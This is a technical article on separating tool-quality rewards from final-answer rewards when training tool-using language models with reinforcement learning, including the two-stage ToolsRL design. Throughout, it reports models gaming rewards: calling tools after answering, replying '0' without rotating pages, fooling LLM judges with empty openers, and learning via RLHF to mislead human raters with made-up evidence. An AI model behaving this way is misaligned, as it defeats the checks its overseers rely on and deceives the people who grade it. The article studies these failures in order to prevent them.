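# Separating tool-quality reward from final-answer reward in reinforcement learning for tool-using models

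## How a tool-using model is rewarded during training

While working on a task, a tool-using language model can send a request to outside software such as a search engine, a code interpreter or a function that crops an image. The software returns a result, which the model can use as it continues writing. Developers often teach this skill by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a program gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and an update to the model makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

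An answer reward scores only the model's final answer. A tool-quality reward scores its tool calls, for instance on whether a crop covers the part of the image that the question is about. Adding the two gives a combined reward, a single number for the whole attempt. Several research groups have instead built systems that keep the two scores separate, in some cases by training tool use first and answers second. Their reasons stem from how the standard training method spreads one score evenly over everything the model wrote.

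### One question, from prompt to score

In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer factual questions with a search engine. The prompt instructs the model to reason first and to put search queries and its final answer between separate pairs of markers. Asked "Which city is the birthplace of the architect of the Sydney Opera House?", the model might write that it needs the architect's name, then write a query for it. When the model writes the query's closing marker, the training program halts it, sends the query to the search engine and pastes the top passages into the text. The passages name Jørn Utzon, so the model writes a query about his birthplace, gets more passages, and writes "Copenhagen" between the answer markers, which ends the attempt. An attempt also ends if the model reaches a fixed limit on the number of actions.

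In reinforcement learning, the policy is the model being trained, treated as a rule for choosing the next action. Dong, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning*, write it as $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$, where $\theta$ denotes the model's adjustable weights. Given the state $s_t$ (the question and everything that has happened up to turn $t$), the policy assigns a probability to each possible action $a_t$, which is either a tool call or a final answer. A trajectory, $\tau$, is one complete attempt, with its reasoning text, tool calls, tool results and final answer.

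Jin and colleagues score a trajectory by exact match, giving it 1 if the answer string equals the reference answer and 0 otherwise. This takes little compute but can reject correct answers, such as "Copenhagen, Denmark" when the reference is "Copenhagen". Where answers vary in wording, developers often use a model judge, a language model that grades an answer or a tool call. Dong and colleagues, who work on questions about images, have a 72-billion-parameter model give a yes-or-no verdict on most answers.

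Neither method scores the searches. A trajectory that ran an irrelevant search and then answered "Copenhagen" from memory gets the same reward of 1 as the one that searched carefully.

### From rewards to advantages

The algorithm that most of this work builds on is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. Older practice trained a second network, about as large as the policy, to estimate how good a result to expect. GRPO drops that network. It samples a group of $G$ trajectories for the same task, scores them $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and uses the group's own average as the expectation:

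$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

$A_i$ is the advantage of trajectory $i$. Its sign sets the direction of the update and its size sets the strength. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes GRPO's advantage as "entirely about the relative value of a completion to its peers".

Suppose the policy makes four attempts at the Opera House question, and two end in the right answer. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. (The exact size depends on the convention for the standard deviation, as *OR Else* (2026) points out; dividing by $G-1$ instead of $G$ would give ±0.87.) The update raises the probability of what the policy wrote in the first two trajectories and lowers the probability of what it wrote in the other two. A cap limits how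 much any single update can gain from moving the policy.

If all four attempts had failed, every reward would equal the mean and every advantage would be zero. *RePO* (2025) lists this as a limitation of GRPO on tasks that are too easy or too hard. On a question that the model never answers correctly, the model learns nothing about searching from an answer reward, even if its searches in one of the four attempts were far better than in the rest.

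### The same advantage for every token

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When the reward comes only at the end, *DeepSeekMath* gives every token of an output the same advantage. For search systems, Jin and colleagues leave the retrieved passages out of the update because the model did not write them. The reasoning, queries and answer stay in, and all get the same advantage.

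Suppose the third trajectory used the same two queries as the first and got the same passages back, but the model then answered "Aalborg", the town where Utzon grew up. Its reward is 0 and its advantage is −1. That −1 correctly penalizes the wrong answer, but it also penalizes the two queries, which were as good as they could be and received +1 in the first trajectory. Working out which actions deserve credit or blame for a result is called the credit assignment problem. A final reward can rank a successful trajectory above failed ones, but *TRACE* (2026) notes that it cannot separate useful calls from redundant or harmful ones within a single trajectory.

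*SLCA-GRPO* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service case in which a user asks whether order A1842 can be returned for a refund to the original payment method. The model correctly looks up the order and then the refund policy, which allows only store credit for opened electronics. The item has been opened, but the model answers yes because the order is within the 30-day window. The trajectory therefore contains two correct calls and a wrong answer. In a companion case, the model calls the order-history function instead of the order-status function used in the reference, but happens to find the delivery date there and reports it correctly. A strong answer score can then reinforce the wrong call.

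Rewarding only the final answer can misjudge a single query, but in principle this does less harm than single cases suggest, because training averages over many groups. If a good query leads to a right answer 80% of the time and a poor one 20% of the time, and the policy writes both equally often, then the good query gets an average advantage of about +0.6 and the poor one about −0.6. The noise slows learning but does not reverse it. Jin and colleagues' results are consistent with this. With an answer reward alone, their trained models beat baselines that retrieve passages without such training by 41% (7-billion-parameter model) and 20% (3 billion) in relative terms. That comparison does not include a tool-quality reward, so it doesn't show whether one would have helped further.

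The averaging can also go wrong. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) analyses a version of GRPO for multi-turn tasks, in which each trajectory counts once for every turn it contains, and adds up the advantages that land on tool-call tokens:

$$C_{\text{tool}} = \frac{M\sigma}{N}\left(\bar m^{+} - \bar m^{-}\right)$$

Here $M$ is the number of turns in the group, $N$ is the number of tokens that enter the update, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards over turns. $\bar m^{+}$ and $\bar m^{-}$ are the average numbers of tool-call tokens per turn in correct and incorrect trajectories. Only the bracket can be negative, so the sign of the total depends on which kind of trajectory has more tool-call tokens per turn. For example, a group might have two correct trajectories with 20 tool-call tokens each and two incorrect ones with 40 each, all two turns long. The advantages are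 again ±1, and the sum over tool-call tokens is 20 + 20 − 40 − 40 = −40, before division by $N$. On balance, the update lowers the probability of the tool calls in the sample. The sign would be the same if the group had more correct trajectories than incorrect ones.

Wrong trajectories tend to contain more calls because a model usually tries again when a call fails. If the trajectory ends in a wrong answer, even a successful retry receives the negative advantage. When the same study trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with a tool, accuracy first rose and then fell below that of a reference without tools. The model kept calling the tool about as often, but a shrinking share of the calls ran successfully. The study's remedy improved that model's mean accuracy on six benchmarks by 3.61 percentage points. The remedy combines a correction of the advantages with two other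 changes, one of which replays calls from earlier successful trajectories, so the total gain does not show how much of the decline came from misplaced credit.

### Ways to use two scores

$R_{\text{ans}}$ is the answer reward and $R_{\text{tool}}$ is the tool-quality reward. Many systems add a term for correct formatting, which the formulas below leave out.

- Answer reward only, as in *Search-R1*: $R = R_{\text{ans}}$.
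- A weighted sum, with a weight $\lambda$ that the developer picks: $R = R_{\text{ans}} + \lambda R_{\text{tool}}$.
- A gated bonus, here one extra point if the answer is right and the number of tool calls $n$ is at least one: $R = R_{\text{ans}} + \mathbb{1}[R_{\text{ans}} > 0.5]\cdot\mathbb{1}[n > 0]$.
- Two stages in time, the design of Dong and colleagues: $R = R_{\text{tool}}$ in the first stage, $R = R_{\text{ans}}$ in the second.
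- Separate advantages, each computed within the group from its own score: $A_t = A^{\text{tool}}$ if token $t$ belongs to the tool-calling part, $A_t = A^{\text{ans}}$ if it belongs to the final answer.
- Separate models, a planner that makes the calls and a second model that writes the answer from the results: $\pi_{\text{plan}}$ maximizes $R_{\text{tool}}$, and $\pi_{\text{ans}}$ produces the text.

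With the weighted sum and $\lambda = 1$, a trajectory with perfect tool calls and a wrong answer scores 1, the same as one with useless calls and a right answer. GRPO receives only the total, so it treats the two trajectories alike.

The gated bonus comes from *DeepEyes* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which trained a vision-language model to zoom into images by cropping them. The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Dong and colleagues used the one-point form of the bonus to reproduce the method. A right answer scores 2 with a crop and 1 without one, and any wrong answer scores 0. In a group with rewards 2, 1, 0, 0, the advantages are roughly +1.5, +0.3, −0.9 and −0.9. The bonus therefore favours zooming among the right answers but adds no reward for a well-placed crop that precedes a wrong answer.

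Zheng and colleagues also trained one version of the model with no bonus and another with an unconditional bonus, then tested all three on benchmarks with questions about small objects in large images.

| Bonus for using the tool | V* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4 | 53.4 | 55.4 |
| Unconditional | 87.4 | 72.1 | 71.8 |
| Only with a right answer | 90.1 | 75.1 | 72.6 |

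Without a bonus, the model soon stopped zooming, and its accuracy on HR-Bench 4K ended below the 68.8 it scored before training. With an unconditional bonus it kept zooming at a low, constant rate, whereas with a bonus gated on a correct result it zoomed increasingly often during training. Zheng and colleagues take this as evidence that the reward for acting has to depend on a correct result. The table supports this by a modest margin. On the two HR-Bench sets, adding a bonus raises accuracy by 16 to 19 points, and gating it adds another one to three.

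The formula counts tool calls regardless of what they return. Dong and colleagues found that a model trained with this bonus often called the tool only after writing its answer. They call this reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing what it was meant to measure.

### Calling at all, calling well, calling seldom

Papers use the phrase "tool reward" for three different quantities, and results about one of them say little about the others.

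The DeepEyes bonus rewards the model simply for calling its tool. Such a reward produces frequent tool use, which can do little to improve accuracy. In *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested DeepEyes and two similar models with and without their zoom tool. All three called the tool on more than 94% of questions, but having it raised their accuracy by at most 3.0 points and lowered it in some tests.

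Rewarding a model for good tool calls requires a standard to compare each call with. *MATCH* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compares each call with a reference call and gives 0.4 for the right tool name, 0.3 more for the right set of argument names, and a final 0.3 for the right argument values. If the reference is a call to a weather tool for Paris in Celsius, calling the same tool for London in Celsius earns 0.7. Calling a different tool earns nothing, even if the arguments match, because the argument scores count only when the tool name is right. For image tools, the standard is usually a region that the crop should cover. This is what "tool-quality reward" means here, and it takes extra work because somebody has to supply the reference calls or regions, or a model judge has to grade each call.

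Some rewards discourage unnecessary tool calls. Liu and colleagues cite OTC-PO, which penalises inefficient calling. Zhao and colleagues add a reward that favours correct answers without the tool on questions the model can already answer reliably from the whole image. This kind of reward can conflict directly with rewards for calling the tool and for calling it well. If a shop sign is legible in the full picture, a precise crop of it would earn both of those rewards even though the call is unnecessary.

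A reward for good tool calls does not cover how the model uses what the tool returns. CodeV, one of three models that Zhao and colleagues tested, had been trained with an explicit reward for zooming into the right region. When they replaced its first crop with one centred on the object in question, the model wrote that the object was not there in 87.9% of cases.

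## How a fluent answer can earn reward without good tool use

When one reward combines an answer score and a tool score, a high answer score can make up for poor tool calls. One argument for separating the two scores is that a policy may learn to skip the tool work and write text that merely reads well, because the answer grader rewards it. Whether this happens depends on the grader, the weight of the tool score, and how often the policy produces such text.

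### A worked example

A policy attempts the same research question twice, and a model judge grades each answer from 0 to 1. In trajectory A the model searches well, for a tool score of 1, and writes a plain answer that the judge scores at 0.5. In trajectory B the model does not search, for a tool score of 0, and writes a fluent invention that the judge scores at 0.9. With a weight $w$ on the tool score and $1-w$ on the answer score, the combined rewards are

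$$R_A = 0.5(1-w) + w = 0.5 + 0.5w, \qquad R_B = 0.9(1-w).$$

B earns more reward than A whenever $w$ is below 2/7, or about 0.29. (In the form $R_{\text{ans}} + \lambda R_{\text{tool}}$, the threshold is $\lambda = 0.4$.) At $w = 0.2$, B gets 0.72 and A gets 0.60. GRPO then raises the probability of everything the model wrote in B and lowers the probability of the searches in A.

A developer can raise the weight on the tool score above 1/2, so that a full point of tool score outweighs any gap in answer scores. But then a trajectory with perfect calls and a wrong answer also earns more reward than one with a right answer and no calls, even if the question didn't need a tool.

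Training in two stages avoids having to choose a weight. A tool-only first stage gives A a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0. An answer-only second stage is the case $w = 0$, so B again earns more than A, 0.9 to 0.5. The loophole therefore remains in the second stage, although that stage starts from a model already trained on tool use.

The starting point matters because GRPO can only reinforce what the policy produces. Dong and colleagues sample 16 trajectories per question. If half of the policy's attempts skip the tool, nearly every group contains at least one that does. If the first stage has cut that share to one in a hundred, about 15% of groups do. However, their second stage runs for 200 updates with a batch size of 256. If only one attempt in a thousand skipped the tool, this would still happen 50 times or more, and each such attempt that scored above its group's average would make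 the next more likely.

A policy that starts the second stage with good search results can also learn to write better answers from them. Once those answers score above 0.9, the answer reward favors searching too. A staged design can therefore work in practice, even though invented answers can still earn reward, if the policy's writing improves before invented answers become common.

### Graders that have the right answer

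An exact-match check rewards B only if its answer equals the reference, so fluency cannot help. The check still rewards a correct answer that the model guessed or recalled. On questions with four options, blind guessing earns an average reward of 0.25.

Rewarding only the final answer does most harm while the policy is still bad at using its tools. A policy might answer 60% of questions correctly from memory but only 50% after searching, because its poor queries return misleading passages. GRPO then reinforces answering from memory, and the policy may stop searching before it learns to search well. If searching raised accuracy to 70%, GRPO would reinforce searching instead. A first stage that rewards only tool use can help here, since it can improve the policy's searching until it beats memory, before answers are rewarded. Dong and colleagues describe similar behaviour in their model, which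 often skipped the tools and guessed from the original image when trained with an answer reward alone.

Other developers adjust the reward or the training data. *ToolVision* (2026) counts how often a model answers a question correctly with at least one tool call and how often without any. A correct answer that used a tool then earns a bonus of 0.5 on questions where the measured benefit from tools is strong, 0.2 where it is weak, and nothing on ordinary questions. A lucky guess without a tool call still earns the answer reward but not the bonus. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026), a report on a 35-billion-parameter agent, describes removing search trajectories that contain obvious guessing from the examples the model learns to imitate. It also warns that an agent that stops too early "may look fluent while failing the task".

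A model judge can be less safe than exact match even when it sees the reference answer, because it may reward responses that contain no answer. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that collapsed this way. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, received the question, the reference answer and the policy's response, and replied yes or no. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, until it was writing only openers such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step," which the judge kept marking correct.

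They then tried ten empty responses, including a blank space and a single colon, on a range of judges and five sets of reasoning questions. The table shows the share of empty responses that each judge accepted, along with its agreement with human graders on ordinary answers (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

| Judge | Accepted, average | Accepted, worst case | Agreement with humans |
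|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

Qwen2.5-72B graded ordinary answers almost as well as GPT-4o but accepted empty ones more than four times as often. A developer who checks a judge only on ordinary answers would miss this flaw, and training pushes the policy towards answers the judge wrongly accepts. Zhao, Liu and colleagues built the last judge in the table by training a 7-billion-parameter model on 160,000 graded answers plus 20,000 one-sentence openers labelled as wrong.

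Simpler fixes had mixed results. Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt cut Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance rate from 87.6% to zero on grade-school mathematics, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on general reasoning questions. Having the judge reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts worsened the mathematics result, raising the rate to 95.5%.

These results concern a cruder weakness than a bias toward fluent prose, since "Solution" is hardly a persuasive answer, but the effect on tool use would be the same. An opener that the judge accepts gets an answer score of 1 and a tool score of 0, so it earns more reward than perfect tool calls followed by a wrong answer at any $w$ below 1/2. Length is closer to style, and *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that weaker judges, even when given the target answer, may accept very long wrong responses.

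### Graders that have no answer to compare with

Many tasks have no reference answer, so the grader has to go by how the response looks. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how this affects human raters. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program.

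For the passage questions, the training reward came from a reward model, a network that imitates human ratings. One version learned from ratings of such arguments and another from general preferences between chatbot responses. For the programs, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people check programs with a few simple tests. Afterwards, 35 people had three minutes to judge each passage answer, and 10 people had ten minutes to judge each program. They earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from before or after the training.

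| Training reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, ratings of arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general preferences | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The models had also invented evidence before training, but raters found the invented evidence more convincing afterwards. In one case, a rater agreed with a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up.

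In a control, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for true correctness instead. Correctness then rose, and the share of wrong outputs that raters accepted grew far less. This suggests that the training reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself. The experiment used small models that are now several generations old, strict time limits and no tools, so its percentages are weak evidence about current systems. It still shows that ordinary training can teach a model to be persuasive without anyone intending it.

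Model judges can also reward wrong answers. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) trained policies against a judge without a reference answer, and the judge's scores rose above the true accuracy. Adding more judges did not help much. A panel of judges from three model families accepted an answer only if all three agreed, but it still passed 55% of the wrong answers that training had produced. Training directly against the panel did not solve this either. Scores did not inflate when the reward was exact match.

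By accepting wrong answers, a lenient judge can raise a policy's score above its true accuracy by at most the share of answers that are wrong. A policy that is right 95% of the time can gain at most five percentage points this way, while one that is right 30% of the time could gain 70. A policy can therefore gain the most unearned reward on questions it cannot yet answer, where good tool use tends to matter most.

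*OPENREWARD* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to the choice between trajectories A and B. A language model answered each question twice, once with a source document and once without it, and judges picked the better answer. Four leading general-purpose models, judging without tools, picked the document-based answer 51% to 58% of the time on average, where chance would give 50%. They did well on questions from Wikipedia (70% to 75%) but badly on medical ones, where DeepSeek-V3.1 picked the document-based answer only 33% of the time.

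Part of this may come from the test, which assumes that the answer written with the document is always better. Even so, if a judge cannot tell researched answers from unresearched ones, a policy gains little reward from doing the research. A 7-billion-parameter judge that Hu and colleagues trained to look things up before deciding reached 91%, but they had trained it on pairs of the same kind.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that when strong judges heard an argument from one side only, most of their errors were endorsements of wrong answers, while a weaker judge rejected right answers about as often as it endorsed wrong ones. Rejecting a right answer can also favour B over A, by giving the plain but well-researched answer too low a score.

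Checking individual claims against evidence catches invented claims, but it doesn't stop a model from padding its answer. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) examined a reward whose main term rises with the number of supported claims. The policy raised its reward by adding claims that were supported but irrelevant to the question, and a repeat of the experiment gave the same result.

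A judge's mistakes do more damage when they follow a pattern. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models in 814 runs to answer factual questions without tools or say "I don't know". When the judge rewarded a wrong answer, the model memorized it for that one question. But when a judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states, the model said "I don't know" to 98% of new questions of that kind. It still knew the answers, and got 94% right when it was not allowed to say "I don't know". A preference for fluent answers is also a pattern, so it seems more likely to spread than an isolated error, though Yue and Vance did not test that.

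### Three reasons to separate the rewards

Graders that reward fluent but made-up answers are one reason developers give for separating tool-quality reward from final-answer reward. Li, Hu and Wang (2025) give three reasons in *Encouraging Good Processes Without the Need for Good Answers*. First, they argue that a policy can exploit a reward based on the final answer where no verified answer exists. Second, learning to plan tool calls and learning to write the final summary often pull the model's weights in opposite directions. Third, a reward based on the final answer penalizes good tool calls when that answer is bad, which is known as the credit assignment problem. They also tested both rewards on 925 trajectories, and the one based on tool use agreed with human labels more often.

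The second reason is that the two objectives can interfere with each other, even when the grader is sound. Each objective has a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises its score fastest. If the tool gradient is $(1, 0)$ and the answer gradient is $(-0.6, 0.8)$, their sum is $(0.4, 0.8)$. To first order, a step along the sum improves each score by only 0.4, whereas a step along that score's own gradient would improve it by 1. Training on one objective at a time avoids this compromise, although the second stage may undo some of what the model learned in the first.

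Dong and colleagues' main argument for separating the rewards is that they interfere with each other. They report that when they optimized tool and answer rewards together, their models often fell back on reasoning in text alone, and they describe the two-stage design as a way to avoid a "potential optimization conflict". The reward hacking they report involves tool calls made after the model has already answered, not a judge swayed by style. Their second stage is also less likely to reward fluent but invented answers than the worked example is, because the judge compares each answer with a reference, and the synthetic chart questions get a numerical score without a judge.

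Interference would produce the fallback to text, but the fallback does not prove that interference occurred. It would also happen if guesses from the original image earned enough answer reward to outweigh the lost tool score, as B's invention does at a low $w$.

Each problem has a different remedy. A perfect answer grader would stop rewarding fabrications, but the two objectives could still interfere, and training would still penalize good queries when the final answer was bad. Training tool use first addresses the interference but doesn't correct a second-stage judge that scores fabrications higher. Computing a separate advantage for tool calls avoids penalizing good queries for bad answers, but the answer judge's scores still train the final-answer tokens, even when those scores favor fabrications.

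A developer can find out which problem is present. If the grader's scores rise during training but accuracy on a hand-checked sample does not, the problem is the grader. Interference is the likelier cause if the tool score and the checked accuracy each improve when trained alone but stall when trained together. Misplaced credit would make good queries rarer after groups in which they mostly preceded wrong answers, even though the grader correctly marked those answers wrong.

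## ToolsRL: a first stage that scores only tool calls

In April 2026, Dong and colleagues at Amazon AGI and Northeastern University published ToolsRL (tool-supervised reinforcement learning), a two-stage system. Stage 1 rewards the model for using image tools correctly, and stage 2 rewards it for correctly answering questions about images, with the tools still available.

Helm and Gurevych (2026), in *Learning to Zoom Efficiently with a Contrastive Curriculum*, give a general argument for this order. During a task, a model decides whether to zoom and then where. In training, it makes sense for the model to learn where to zoom first, because a model that zooms badly tends to stop using the tool. They conclude that training needs a measure of how well the model uses the tool, separate from the final-answer reward. ToolsRL gets this measure from tasks for which the developers already know the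 correct tool use.

### Tools with a known correct use

The model can use simple image-editing functions to zoom in on a rectangle, rotate or flip an image, draw horizontal or vertical lines, and mark points. ToolsRL does not use other models as tools, such as one that outlines objects.

The model makes at most one call per turn. Each call produces a new image, and the images in a trajectory are numbered from 0, the original. The model can apply its next call to any of them, so after a bad crop it can return to the original and try again.

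For each tool, Dong and colleagues found a cheap way to obtain the correct use:

| Tool | Source of the correct use | Stage 1 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Zoom | Boxes around the objects in the question, which existing datasets supply | 14,000 |
| Rotate, flip | The reverse of a random turn or flip that the developers applied to a document page | Up to 3,000 |
| Draw lines, mark points | Charts that a program generates, storing the position of every point | 6,000 |

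The program generates two kinds of chart task. In the first, the task is to give the coordinates of a labelled point, and the correct tool use is to draw a line from that point to the axis. In the second, the chart shows 8 to 20 points but labels only one, say F. The task might be to count the points that are both to the right of F and below it. The correct tool use is to draw lines through F as boundaries and mark the points that qualify.

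All positions are in pixels, not chart units. A point at chart coordinates (15, 10) might be at pixel column 157 and row 200, and the model has to pass those pixel values to the tool.

Many earlier systems taught tool use through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates complete example trajectories, including the reasoning text. Developers often get these trajectories by prompting a stronger model, and must curate them carefully. ToolsRL needs only the target, such as a box or an orientation. The model learns by trial and error, and earns the reward for any sequence of tool calls that reaches the target.

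### Scoring a crop

To score a zoom call, Dong and colleagues compare the model's crop $b$ with the correct box $g$, pixel by pixel. True positives (TP) are target pixels inside the crop. False positives (FP) are pixels in the crop that lie outside the target, and false negatives (FN) are target pixels that the crop misses. The score is a modified version of F1, a standard measure of overlap:

$$\mathrm{ModF1}(b,g) = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + w_{fp}\,FP + w_{fn}\,FN}, \qquad w_{fp} = 0.1,\; w_{fn} = 1$$

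Ordinary F1 sets both weights to 1. Suppose the target covers 10,000 pixels and lies wholly inside a crop of 60,000 pixels. Then TP is 10,000, FP is 50,000 and FN is 0. Ordinary F1 gives 20,000/70,000, or 0.29, while the modified score is 20,000/25,000, or 0.80. The same target gives these scores for other crops:

| Crop | Ordinary F1 | Modified F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the target | 1.00 | 1.00 |
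| The whole target in a 60,000-pixel crop | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Half the target and nothing else | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| An entire image of one million pixels | 0.02 | 0.17 |

Ordinary F1 ranks the half-target crop above the generous one, and the modified score reverses that order. This suits the task because a model can usually read a street sign with some extra background around it, but a crop that cuts the sign in half may remove the answer.

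Helm and Gurevych provide independent support for this choice. They built images out of grids in which every cell shows either a muffin or a chihuahua, which look alike from a distance. They knew which cell each question was about, so they could measure crop quality separately from the answer. Of the measures they compared, recall (the share of the target that the crop covers) correlated most strongly with answering correctly. This is a correlation on synthetic images, but it is consistent with Dong and colleagues' weights.

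The formula can return any value from 0 to 1, but the reward may be all or nothing. Dong and colleagues list a threshold of 0.5 for zoom rewards but don't explain how it works. A figure in their supplement shows an oversized crop that earns 0 under ordinary F1 and 1 under the modified version. If the threshold rounds the modified score up or down, a crop that contains the whole target earns full reward as long as its area is at most 21 times the target's. The model could then select the entire image and earn full reward whenever the target fills at least about 5% of it. Rounding would also give full reward to the half-target crop in the table, which undercuts the purpose of the weights. Selecting the entire image would work less often for small targets in large images, which are common in this training data.

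When a question involves several objects, the formula compares each crop with all of their boxes and keeps the best match:

$$R_{\text{zoom}} = \max_{g_i} \mathrm{ModF1}(b, g_i)$$

### Scoring an orientation and a drawing

For rotation and flipping, the reward depends only on whether the current image $I_t$ has the correct orientation $o^*$:

$$R_{\text{rotflip}} = \mathbb{1}[\,o(I_t) = o^*\,]$$

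If the developers turned a page 90 degrees clockwise, the model can earn a reward of 1 by rotating it another 270 degrees clockwise, either in one step or by 180 degrees and then 90. The reward depends on the final image, so a page that is still sideways or upside down earns 0, even if it is closer to upright than before.

For lines and points, the reward falls gradually with distance. A drawn mark $p$ at distance $d$ from the correct mark $p^*$ gets the similarity score

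$$s(p,p^*) = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{d(p,p^*)}{T}\right)$$

where $T$ is the distance at which the score reaches zero. For a vertical line, $T$ is a quarter of the image's width, and for a horizontal line it is a quarter of the height. For a point, $T$ is the diagonal of a rectangle with those two lengths as sides. On a chart of 768 by 576 pixels, the three values are 192, 144 and 240 pixels. A vertical line 48 pixels from its correct position therefore scores 0.75. If the horizontal axis runs from 0 to 40 across the full width of the image, that line is off by 2.5 units.

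This scoring is lenient for a tool meant for reading exact values, but it lets GRPO distinguish between attempts that miss. If one attempt places the line 96 pixels away and another places it 48 pixels away, they score 0.5 and 0.75, so the update favours the closer one. Dong and colleagues also tried an all-or-nothing reward that required a mark within 10 pixels of the correct position. Both attempts would score 0 under that rule, and when every attempt in a group misses, GRPO has no difference in reward to learn from. They found that the model rarely discovered useful drawing with the stricter rule.

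Many charts need several marks, so the system pairs them one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest total similarity, $S_{TP}$. (The procedure is called Hungarian matching.) With $|C|$ marks drawn and $|G|$ correct marks, the reward is

$$R_{\text{draw}} = \frac{2\,S_{TP}}{|C| + |G|}$$

Suppose the correct drawing has two lines. If the model draws two lines that score 0.75 each, $S_{TP} = 1.5$ and the reward is 3/4. Adding a third, useless line lowers the reward to 3/5. If the model draws only one line, but perfectly, the reward is 2/3. Repeating a correct line doesn't help, because only one copy can be matched with the correct line while all copies count in the denominator.

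### The model reports an image number

A stage 1 task gives the model a question about an image but does not require or reward an answer to it. In one example from the supplement, the question is whether a hot dog is on the right side of a cup, and the prompt lists the two objects. The instruction is "Zoom in to find these objects and report the zoom call index for each". If the second crop shows the hot dog and the fourth shows the cup, the correct reply is 2 for the hot dog and 4 for the cup.

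Rotation and drawing tasks have the same form. The model rotates a page until it is readable, or draws the lines that a chart question needs, and then reports the number of the correct resulting image.

The stage 1 reward combines two tool scores with a format reward:

$$R_{\text{stage 1}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(R^{\text{global}}_{\text{tool}} + R^{\text{answer}}_{\text{tool}}\right) + R_{\text{format}}$$

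$$R^{\text{global}}_{\text{tool}} = \max_{t} R_{\text{task}}(s_t), \qquad R^{\text{answer}}_{\text{tool}} = R_{\text{task}}(s_{t_{\text{answer}}})$$

$R_{\text{task}}$ is the zoom, orientation or drawing score, depending on the task. The global score is the best result in the trajectory. The answer-conditioned score is the result for the image that the model names in its reply, $t_{\text{answer}}$. Despite its name, this score is unrelated to the gated bonus in DeepEyes, which depends on a correct answer to the question. The format reward, taken from Zheng and colleagues, penalizes badly structured output.

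Suppose the model makes three crops that score 0.1, 0.8 and 0.3. The global score is 0.8 whatever the model replies. The two tool scores average 0.8 if the model names the second crop and 0.55 if it names the third.

Rotation shows why the global score is not enough by itself. Dong and colleagues alter a page with one of three rotations or two flips. A model could apply each of the five corrections separately to the altered page within its limit of ten tool turns. One of the resulting images must be upright, so the global score would be 1 even if the model could not tell which. If it then named one of the five at random, it would be right a fifth of the time and earn an average tool reward of 0.6, compared with 1 for a model that recognizes the upright page.

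The answer-conditioned score has the opposite weakness when used alone. If the model makes a perfect crop but names another image, it gets no credit for finding the target. Early in training, this could discourage the exploration that leads to good crops. Dong and colleagues report that training the model with the global score alone led to many redundant calls, while training it with the answer-conditioned score alone led it to use tools sparingly.

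The formulas don't fully cover questions about several objects. The global score keeps only the best match, so a perfect crop of the cup earns a full global score even if the model never finds the hot dog. The answer-conditioned formula includes only one image number, and Dong and colleagues don't explain how they combine the two numbers this task requires.

In Stage 1, a wrong final answer can't lower the reward for good tool calls. A model can earn full reward for finding a street sign that it would then misread, because it never has to read the sign. But Stage 1 still doesn't assign credit to individual calls, because taking the maximum reduces all their scores to one number. If a trajectory has one excellent crop and three useless ones, GRPO reinforces all four calls when its total reward is above the group's average.

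### A shortcut through upright pages

At first, Dong and colleagues included some unaltered, upright pages among the stage 1 rotation tasks. The correct reply for these pages is 0. Under the formulas above, a model that replies "0" without making any tool calls earns full tool reward.

The model learned to reply "0" on altered pages too. Dong and colleagues call this reward hacking and attribute it to upright pages being much easier to get right. GRPO may also have helped the habit persist, because every advantage is zero when all 16 attempts at a sideways page are an immediate "0". Upright pages still reinforce the reply whenever another attempt in the group does worse.

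To address this, they removed the upright pages from the stage 1 data and left the reward unchanged. "0" was then never correct, so the model had to rotate or flip the page to earn any tool reward. They compared the two versions on DocVQA-RF, a test of questions about document pages, about 70% of which are rotated or flipped.

| Pages in stage 1 | Score on DocVQA-RF | Average tool calls |
|---|---|---|
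| Altered and upright | 67.1 | 6.98 |
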